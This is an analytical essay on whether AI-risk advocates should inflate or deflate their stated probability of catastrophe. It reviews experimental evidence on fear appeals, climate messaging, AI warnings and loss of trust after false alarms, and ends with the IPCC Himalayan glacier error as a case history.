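In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the direction and size of the advocate's bias. With AI, even the direction can be unclear. An executive who says that AI might kill everyone could be trying to win support for regulation, to make the company's product sound powerful, or to say what he thinks. A listener who can't tell whether to adjust the stated probability up or down has no good way to correct it.

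The speaker in that model also knows the true state of the world, while an advocate has only her own judgement. Even if listeners decode her statement perfectly, they learn only her credence, which may be badly wrong. This difference matters when listeners compare several experts. Wolitzky describes models in which a listener gets the truth from two informed speakers by responding to any disagreement in a way that both would dislike. That works if both know the truth, since a disagreement then proves that someone lied. But LeCun and Yudkowsky could both be sincere and still disagree as widely as they do.

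Reducing everything to one number can make communication look harder than it is. Wolitzky gives an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh of a seller with two products who wants the buyer to buy either one. She can't credibly say that both are excellent, but she can credibly say which is better, because she has no reason to lie about that. Her advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the buyer gains too. Similarly, a government might believe an advocate for more AI safety spending when she says that an AI takeover is a bigger danger than terrorists misusing AI, even if it discounts the probability she gives for each. That would fail if she favoured one of the two, for instance because her own research was on takeover.

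These models cannot show how much real audiences discount what they hear, because the speaker's bias, the disincentive to lie and the share of credulous listeners are all inputs that someone has to measure or guess. The calculation that gave 12.5% also assumes that listeners know exactly half the people who say "20%" believe it. A cynic who assumes that all of them privately believe 5% will infer 5%, a trusting listener will infer 20%, and both will misjudge the group's average belief by 7.5 percentage points. Whether seeing one warning fail makes people more cynical is a question for experiments on trust.

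## Experiments on whether frightening messages lead to action

Advocates who inflate their p(doom) assume that a higher number will make people do more about AI, while those who lower it often assume that their real number would make people panic or give up. Psychologists have studied similar questions since the 1950s in experiments on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. Most of the experiments used warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Fear appeals usually move people a little in the intended direction, but that doesn't show whether a false probability would move them further than a true one.

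### Threat, efficacy and denial

Some early researchers thought that more frightening messages were always more persuasive, while others thought that people would stop listening if a message frightened them too much. *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, in which the outcome depends on whether people think they can do anything about the danger.

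In this model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they consider efficacy, meaning whether an available action would work and whether they are able to take it. People who think efficacy is high try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who think it is low control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message.

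Suppose a father hears an advocate say on the radio that there is a 20% chance of AI killing everyone, including his children. If she asks him to phone his representative about a particular bill, and he believes such calls make a difference, he may call. If she says only that companies are racing ahead and nobody knows how to stop them, he may decide that she is a crank. Witte's theory implies that in the second case, raising the number from 5% to 20% could make him less likely to act, because it would frighten him more without giving him any way to reduce the danger.

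On a strong reading of the theory, a frightening message that offers no remedy leaves people less willing to act than if they had never heard it. *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary by the research organisation ORAU, warns health communicators that this can happen. On a weak reading, such a message is only less effective than one that offers a remedy.

### What 248 samples show

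In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested both readings in a meta-analysis that combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or none at all.

On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person who received a frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. The table gives the average effect for several kinds of message, in standard deviations.

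| Kind of message | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
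| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

Messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive effect, which supports the weak reading over the strong one. Fear appeals worked slightly better on audiences with more women. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

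That is reassuring for advocates, but most of the studies were about health. A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement already knows that quitting would help, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Few people know of anything comparable they could do about AI, so a warning about extinction that suggests no action might have a smaller effect than the 0.21 in the table.

The effects also varied a lot around the averages. The lowest estimate was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem. Its confidence interval was −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could well be zero or slightly positive. Still, an AI engineer who is proud of her work and hears that it may kill everyone is in much the same position as those audiences.

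The most relevant comparison for exaggeration is between very frightening and moderately frightening messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues had 21 samples from studies that used at least three levels of fear, and the very frightening messages did no better, with an average difference of −0.05 and an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. If a 5% chance that everyone dies is already frightening, saying 20% may add nothing. But the interval is wide, and a higher probability isn't the same as a more frightening description. The result is no evidence that exaggerating would help an advocate, though a modest gain remains possible.

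According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, critics still argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects. The dispute is hard to settle partly because the comparisons in the table are mostly between different studies. Messages with efficacy statements may have differed from the others in other ways, so the statements may not account for the whole difference.

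Researchers measure what people think far more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It used a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

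### Gloomy messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking is, because no individual can remove the danger alone. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole's 2009 article "Fear Won't Do It" reported how people in Britain responded to different images of climate change. Dramatic and frightening pictures caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but tended to leave them feeling distant from it or unable to help. Images connected with everyday life were more engaging. Much of this evidence came from interviews and discussions with small groups, so it is more useful for explaining how helplessness might arise than for measuring how common it is.

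In "Apocalypse Soon?" (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed another reason why gloomy messages fail. Many people believe the world is basically fair, and a disaster that will hurt innocent children contradicts that belief. In their first experiment, 97 Berkeley students read an article about global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical of global warming after the dire ending. In the second, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences before watching frightening videos about warming. Those whose sentences described the world as just ended up more sceptical and less willing to reduce their carbon footprint than the others.

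These samples are small. The hopeful article in the first experiment was less frightening than the dire one and also offered solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of having no remedy, a distinction Witte's theory depends on.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One message used "doom and gloom" to produce negative emotions about the consequences of climate change. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a task that paid for real trees.

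The gloomy message did best at getting people to share information, though sharing a post takes only a few seconds. It raised willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, and it worked even on people who mostly didn't believe in climate change.

Participants earned trees by searching screens of numbers for particular combinations. Each page they completed paid for one tree, up to eight. None of the 11 approaches increased the number of pages people completed, and several, including the gloomy message, reduced it. The gloomy message also lowered support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.

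Even the best approaches had small effects on belief and support for policies. Making climate change feel closer raised belief by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised support for policies by 2.6 points. Belief already averaged about 86, which left little room for it to rise.

The gloomy message looked very successful on social media, but the tree task is a better, though imperfect, guide for an advocate who needs people to spend an evening writing to their representatives. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the most time, so some participants may have planted fewer trees because they were tired or in a hurry. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other approaches appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. They suggest that dwelling on the consequences may have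 made planting a few trees seem futile, but they did not test that explanation.

In a linked experiment, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict the results for American participants. The academics predicted effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted effects on tree planting well compared with simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to justify a false p(doom) by its results, because she has to predict what a message will make people do.

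### Experiments with warnings about AI

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone.

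The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

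The question about capability was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone might think AI is capable of killing everyone but very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi recognised the problem and added separate questions about likelihood and impact in the later experiments. The main finding is about people's opinions and doesn't show whether governments or funders are distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction.

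In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked which warnings would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked first overall, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, existential risk ranked fourth.

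This method ranks the messages clearly but doesn't show how many people would act. The existential messages could have persuaded many participants and still ranked below the others. People are also bad at predicting what will move them to act, and the researchers did not check whether anyone later signed or wrote anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low ranking partly by arguing that reminders of death make people defensive. The meta-analysis of fear appeals gives this explanation little support. In the 89 samples whose messages mentioned death, the average effect was still positive, at 0.16 when researchers measured it on the same day and 0.35 when they did so more than two weeks later. A simpler explanation is that people can picture losing a job, and many know someone who has lost one.

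The ranking also creates a temptation to mislead people without giving false numbers. Trippenbach and colleagues say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for rules that would reduce AI risks generally. An advocate can do this honestly if she also cares about jobs and children. If she wants a law mainly to prevent extinction but lets audiences think her main reason is unemployment, she is misleading them by selective emphasis.

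Two further studies measured how much people's views change when they hear the case for AI risk in detail. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

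*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found little change in experts after they read articles on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show that the articles caused the increase.

The rise of 20 percentage points can't be applied to the public, because the Harvard audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group. But the difference between newcomers and experts makes sense, since newcomers have less knowledge to check a speaker's claims against. If it holds elsewhere, an inflated probability would most influence the people least able to recognise it as inflated.

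None of these studies tested the same warning with different probabilities on similar groups. They compared subjects, messages, or opinions before and after a discussion. They therefore can't show whether an advocate would prompt more action by saying "20%" than "5%", let alone whether the extra action would justify lying about the probability.

### Panic and fatalism

Sociologists who study disasters usually reserve the word "panic" for frantic flight in which people stop caring about anyone else. Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center in 1963, spent decades studying how people behave in disasters and concluded that such panic is rare.

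In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. A young busboy went on stage to tell the audience about the fire and point out the exits, but some guests thought he was part of the comedy act. The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements and found that most people stayed orderly and helped each other, even as it became harder to escape. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues collected accounts from survivors of the 2005 London bombings, who also described much more helping than selfishness.

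This evidence weakens even the defence of an usher who tells a theatre crowd that a possible fire is almost certainly a false alarm. People usually leave in an orderly way when they know the truth, and playing down the danger may delay them.

The danger from AI differs from a fire because people can't run from it and it may last for decades. Warning people about it might cause lasting anxiety or push a government into passing a badly written law. Those would be real harms, but we can't tell how likely they are from research on crowds in burning buildings. Someone who wants to hide a 30% estimate to prevent "panic" should say which of these harms she means and what evidence she has for it.

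Fatalism is a more plausible danger. Frightening climate images left some of O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole's participants feeling helpless, and the gloomy message in the 63-country study reduced effort on the tree task. In the meta-analysis, though, fear appeals worked on average even without an efficacy statement. These results suggest that a frightening message can discourage some people from some kinds of effort, but they don't show that most people give up when they hear a high probability.

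If people become fatalistic because they have nothing useful to do, giving them a lower number doesn't address the cause. Suppose an advocate thinks the probability of catastrophe is 60%. Her estimate is 70% without an enforced international agreement and 20% with one, and she gives such an agreement a one-in-five chance. She could share both conditional forecasts and explain how listeners can support an agreement, rather than say 10% to keep them hopeful. This tells them that something would help, as an efficacy statement is meant to do, and she believes every number she gives.

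An advocate must be honest about the remedy too. If she thinks a petition has almost no chance of influencing the government, she shouldn't tell people that signing it will save their children. Exaggerating the petition's effect misleads people about what to do with their time, even when the probability of catastrophe she gives is accurate.

### Frightening people without false numbers

Fear appeals can be truthful. In a 1984 Dutch experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues use to illustrate their categories, the researchers told women that one in 14 would develop breast cancer. The more personal version of the message added, "You also run that risk!", which made the danger feel closer without changing the probability. An AI advocate could similarly say that a 5% chance of extinction includes a chance that the listener's own family will die.

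The same experiment shows how easy it is to emphasize selectively while making only true statements. The researchers made breast cancer sound worse by contrasting it with cancer of the uterus, from which 90 to 95% of patients recovered, and milder by contrasting it with lung cancer, which killed 90%. An advocate can likewise make a 5% risk of extinction seem larger by comparing it only with the risk of dying in a plane crash, or smaller by comparing it only with Yudkowsky's 95%. Giving both comparisons would be fairer.

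Advocates may not need vivid presentation. Tannenbaum (2015), in a dissertation on the same research, defines vivid messages as colourful, graphic or otherwise attention-grabbing images. In the published meta-analysis, messages that relied on text had an average effect of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for pictures and videos. The confidence intervals overlap, so this doesn't prove that text works better.

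Vlasceanu and colleagues deliberately used no deception in their messages, including the frightening one that raised willingness to share by 12.1%. This matters for the consequentialist case for misreporting, which assumes that honest warnings don't move people. The benefit of a lie is only what it adds to the best honest message. If an honest warning would win over 50 legislators and a false one 52, the lie gains only two votes.

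Even an accurate number can fail to change what people do. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), another comparison of many approaches, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour. A carbon footprint is a different kind of number from a probability of extinction, but the result is a reason to doubt that the figure itself moves people.

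Researchers could test this directly by giving three groups an article in which a scientist writes about AI and recommends an action, varying only the stated probability of catastrophe (5%, 20% or 50%). They would count how many people in each group wrote to a representative or gave up part of their payment to support AI safety. If they measured the results on a continuous scale, they would need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups. The total would be about 4,700 people, slightly fewer than the 4,800 in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment.

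Running the experiment with and without a believable remedy would also help, though it would require twice as many people. If 20% produced more action than 5% only when people were offered a believable remedy, that would support Witte's theory. If the number made no difference in either case, advocates would have little reason to overstate or understate it. If higher numbers produced more action, researchers would still need to find out how much of the increase remained once people learned that the speaker believed 5%.

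## Experiments on trust after a warning proves exaggerated or false

The earlier break-even calculation for a lie about p(doom) assumed that exposure would lower a policy's chances by 10 percentage points. That figure was invented, and no experiment has measured the real one. But psychologists and economists have measured how much trust people lose in forecasters whose warnings fail and in advisers who turn out to be overconfident. Most of these forecasters and advisers were mistaken rather than dishonest, so the results apply more to an advocate whose predictions fail than to one caught lying.

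### Honest warnings that don't come true

Someone who says there is a 10% chance of a flood this week expects no flood nine times out of ten, so a dry week doesn't show that she was wrong. Nor would a dry week reveal that she had said 50% while believing 10%. Exaggeration can be detected only over many warnings. If the chance of a flood is 10% each time, there is about a 35% chance that no flood follows any of ten separate warnings. If it were 50%, as the exaggerator says, that chance would be about 0.1%. A listener who keeps count can therefore detect exaggeration, but shouldn't hold a single dry week against an honest forecaster.

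In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), 240 students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing a larger sum. Each group saw the probability of the loss in each round, a flat recommendation to pay or take the risk, both, or neither. All the forecasts were honest, and the recommendations were the best advice on average.

Seeing the probability helped most when the forecast favored a choice players would not normally make. When paying was expensive, for example, most players took the risk by default. If the probability of a loss was high enough to make paying worthwhile, players who saw the probability paid 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation.

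Each such forecast that proved wrong also lowered the estimated odds that players would follow the next one, by about 5% among those who saw probabilities and 9% among those who saw only recommendations. Players gave some credit for honestly stated uncertainty, but still penalised forecasts for outcomes that the probabilities allowed for. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining how the recommendations were calculated did not substitute for showing the probability.

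Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, found a similar tendency when people judged how well informed a speaker was. The judges had trouble working out the speakers' strategies and reacted too strongly to whether a report proved accurate, which means an honest speaker can lose credibility through bad luck.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the task in more detail. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers set a computer aid to recommend salting at different probabilities for different groups. LeClerc analysed results from 354 participants, including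 a control group that received no advice. The table shows how much the participants who received advice trusted the forecasts, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Advice to salt that proved unnecessary | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice plus probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 |
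| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The aid that advised salting at a 10% probability is the most like an alarmist of those tested, and its users trusted the forecasts least. But the differences are small, partly because the most and least cautious aids had fairly similar rates of false alarms. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, decisions or willingness to follow the advice. Across all the groups in the table, showing the probability alongside the advice improved decisions, slightly raised trust and made people more willing to follow the advice.

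Another of LeClerc's results supports the worry that honest low probabilities don't persuade people to act. When the chance of freezing was about 17 to 23%, high enough in that version of the task to justify salting, people who saw the probability salted less often than people who saw only the expected temperature. LeClerc then gave participants both the probability and a recommendation to salt. They failed to salt when needed about as often as people who saw only the temperature, and they made fewer mistakes overall. An advocate who fears that 5% will sound negligible could likewise say 5% and explain why that risk justifies a precaution.

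LeClerc also found that people who began with a run of poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved.

### Tornado warnings

Outside the laboratory, the evidence on false alarms conflicts. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. If that is right, false alarms can lead to more deaths even when forecasters are doing their best.

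Surveys suggest that people may not know how often their local warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that residents of the southeastern United States thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. Their impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate did not predict whether they took shelter. If anything, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves.

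Deaths are a better measure of what is at stake than survey answers, because people don't always do what they say they will. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully account for, and it is hard to see how residents could ignore warnings because of a false-alarm rate they don't know. As further evidence that people tolerate false alarms, LeClerc cites the finding that most people who evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again.

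Failing to warn can also damage trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes lasting criticism after eruptions that authorities failed to warn about, such as the 2019 eruption at Whakaari, New Zealand. An advocate who understates p(doom) might face similar criticism after an AI disaster short of extinction that she had privately thought likely.

### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

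People judge an adviser partly by whether her confidence was justified. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. Some advisers claimed to be about 95% sure of each answer, others about 30%. After five rounds in which participants learned the true weights, confident advisers who were wrong had the lowest credibility, at 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for unsure advisers who were wrong. Among advisers who were right, the confident ones scored slightly higher.

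A second experiment, with 377 people, is more relevant to p(doom) because some participants never learned the true weights. They moved 93% of the way from their own guess to the adviser's when the adviser was confident, compared with 60% when the adviser was unsure, whether or not the advice was right. Other participants could pay to learn the true weights, but the adviser's confidence made them less likely to do so. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever paid, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

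In this experiment, confidence meant certainty about an answer, which differs from assigning a high probability to disaster. Someone can be very sure that p(doom) is 5%, or tentatively suggest 50%. The findings apply most directly to an advocate who exaggerates how sure she is of her estimate.

Speakers can avoid some of the penalty by conveying confidence nonverbally. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose between two candidates to be their partner on a test of reading emotions in faces. In one group, the confident candidate said he had done better than the vast majority of people. In another, he said nothing about his performance but sat expansively and spoke in a confident voice. About 68% of people in each group initially preferred him to a cautious candidate.

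Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Of those who had read the boast, 60% now chose the cautious candidate, while 67% of those who had only seen the confident manner still chose the confident one. A replication with 201 people and a different task produced almost the same result. Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since it is hard to prove that someone made a false claim just by speaking loudly. The confident manner lost its advantage when it was clearly tied to a claim that people could check.

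Norms that cover only stated numbers have a gap. An advocate who talks gravely about the end of humanity without giving a number may mislead people as much as one who says "20% by 2050", yet lose less trust when her fears prove excessive, because critics have no specific figure to cite against her.

*Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studied leaders who knew more than their followers about a joint investment and often gained more from it. To protect their credibility, the leaders sometimes held back from recommending investments that could have paid off. But followers in that game could see how the investments turned out, which gave leaders a reason for restraint that advocates mostly lack.

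### Whether admitting uncertainty loses trust

Advocates may exaggerate their certainty because they expect listeners to mistake doubt for incompetence. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this expectation, one of them on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

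On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 when it was given alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The range had no effect on trust in the people who wrote the report. The vague sentence slightly reduced that trust, but the reduction did not appear in a second experiment.

These figures described the past or present, and their ranges were narrow. The unemployment estimate, for instance, varied by only about 5% either way. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested conditions closer to those of AI forecasting. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number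 but not in its source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges had similarly little effect on trust when the figures were projections of deaths.

Kreps and colleagues ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 with more than 6,000 Americans and found that emphasising uncertainty in projections can sometimes reduce trust in science. Downplaying uncertainty could raise support for a while, but later changes in the projections could weaken that gain or even lower trust. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that admitting uncertainty would harm trust more when the evidence agreed with what listeners already believed. Advocates may therefore be most tempted to leave out their doubts when addressing people who already fear AI.

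An advocate may gain less from sounding certain than she expects. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults were asked to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective, and the other that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate. At first, the two groups trusted the spokesperson equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated.

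Both groups then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the flat 60%. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The hedged announcement was wrong too, since the new figure was outside its 50 to 70% range, but it still gave the spokesperson some protection, perhaps because people had expected the estimate to change.

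Batteux and colleagues note similar results for forecasts of terrorist attacks and investment returns, but not for geological forecasts, where admitting uncertainty made no clear difference. An advocate who says "between 2% and 15%, and I can't narrow it down" would probably lose little trust, and if she later had to change her estimate, she might lose less than an advocate who had given a more definite one.

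### Open advocacy and well-meant lies

An advocate might also hide her doubts because she thinks people distrust campaigners. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a new finding to a call for a particular policy. His credibility fell measurably only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. *Advocacy*, an interview study with 47 climate scientists, draws on this kind of evidence to conclude that scientists can campaign without losing the public's trust, particularly when they support widely accepted measures.

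*Out of the labs and into the streets* (2025) found that reading about scientists' involvement in climate protests changed none of the outcomes it measured in a large American sample. But only 29% of those who read about a scientist's involvement mentioned it when describing the article, so many may not have noticed it.

These studies suggest that an AI researcher can openly support a popular measure, such as safety testing, without losing credibility. Calling for a worldwide halt might damage her credibility, as the call for nuclear power did. None of the studies tested the discounting theory's prediction that listeners discount a probability because the speaker wants a law passed.

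People who catch an advocate exaggerating may trust her word less even if they believe she meant well. Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer tested something close to this in "Prosocial Lies" (2015). Participants were more willing to hand money to someone who had told a lie that benefited another person than to someone who had told a selfish truth. They trusted the liar's goodwill, but well-meant lies made people less trusting when they had to decide whether to rely on that person's word or check it.

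Someone who reads a stated probability needs to trust the speaker's word. People who learned that an advocate had exaggerated with good intentions might still think she was kind, and even donate to her charity, but ignore her next estimate. The lies in the experiments were also more obviously kind than an exaggerated warning that makes listeners lose money or a job.

### Damage to other speakers

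The consequentialist calculation also included the risk that people would lose trust in honest researchers after one colleague was exposed. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. Kotcher and colleagues found that none of their fictional scientist's statements changed trust in climate scientists generally, but he had only expressed opinions and nobody had caught him in a falsehood.

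*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt important information was missing, including about harms and uncertainties. This suggests that distrust can spread from one vaccine to others. But the respondents were already hesitant, they were explaining their own change of mind, and there was no comparison group, so the survey can't show how much of their scepticism the communication caused.

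### Exposure when nobody can check the main claim

The closest experimental comparison to a claim about extinction is the group that never learned the true weights in the photographs. Confident advisers kept their influence over that group no matter how wrong they were. An advocate who exaggerates the probability of extinction could likewise keep her influence for decades unless something other than the outcome reveals the exaggeration.

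None of these experiments tested what happens when a leaked email shows that an advocate who has been saying 20% in public told a friend the same week that she believed 5%. Such a leak would probably damage trust more than a failed forecast, because she couldn't blame bad luck, and the results on well-meant lies suggest that good motives wouldn't restore faith in her numbers.

But she would have excuses that an overconfident test-taker lacks. She could say that the two numbers referred to different outcomes, or that one was her independent estimate and the other took her colleagues' views into account. Some listeners would believe her, since honest speakers do give different numbers for those reasons, as Geoffrey Hinton may have done. The same ambiguity could lead listeners to suspect honest speakers whose private estimates leaked.

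Advocates are more often exposed by a failed near-term prediction. If an advocate says that AI will cause a major blackout within two years, people will be able to see whether it does. Tenney and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which eyewitnesses who were confidently wrong about one memory became less believable about others. Listeners may similarly trust an advocate's estimate of extinction risk less after her blackout prediction fails, even if she reached the two by quite different reasoning. Giving an honest probability for the blackout should reduce that loss of trust, though Bolton and Katok's results suggest it wouldn't prevent it entirely.

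Much of the public would never hear about either kind of exposure. When Sah and colleagues let participants buy immediate feedback on whether an adviser was right, they bought it only about 22% of the time. Few radio listeners will search for an advocate's old predictions, so her credibility will depend largely on whether journalists and opponents do.

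## Case histories from climate and public health

Journalists and opponents have spent decades checking warnings about climate change, and since 2020 they have also checked official statements about COVID-19. The statements that failed those checks are the nearest real-world counterpart to a p(doom) exposed as misleading. They also show how hard it is to establish that a speaker didn't believe what she said.

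### The Himalayan glaciers

In a 2007 volume on the effects of climate change, the IPCC wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was very high. In the next sentence, it wrote that their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, although Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000.

Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, traced both sentences to a 1999 article in the Indian magazine *Down to Earth*. The area figures originally came from the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, who was describing all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. The IPCC authors also copied a table in which someone had divided a glacier's retreat over 121 years by 21, which made the retreat look almost six times as fast as it was.

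Reviewers noticed several problems before publication. One pointed out that the glaciers couldn't both disappear and cover 100,000 square kilometres, and the Japanese government questioned the probability. The authors told reviewers eight times that they had revised the section, but in five of those cases they had changed nothing.

The claim stood for almost three years. In 2009, India's environment ministry reported no evidence that climate change was shrinking Himalayan glaciers, and the IPCC's chairman accused it of "arrogance", according to Physics Today's *India denies global warming link to melting glaciers* (2009). Two months later, the IPCC (2010) expressed regret for relying on "poorly substantiated estimates". In its next assessment, it projected that the glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 with 1.8 °C of warming and by 68% with 3.7 °C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC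 Finally Acknowledges Its “Himalayan Blunder”*.

The *Mail on Sunday* quoted Murari Lal, a lead author of the chapter, as saying his team had highlighted the claim to push politicians into acting. In Science News' *Indian climatologist disputes charges over Himalayan projection*, Lal denied saying this. He said none of the chapter's authors was a glaciologist and they had trusted a report by the conservation group WWF. Banerjee and Collins found that the chapter's text matched the magazine article much more closely than the WWF report, so Lal's account may not be accurate either.

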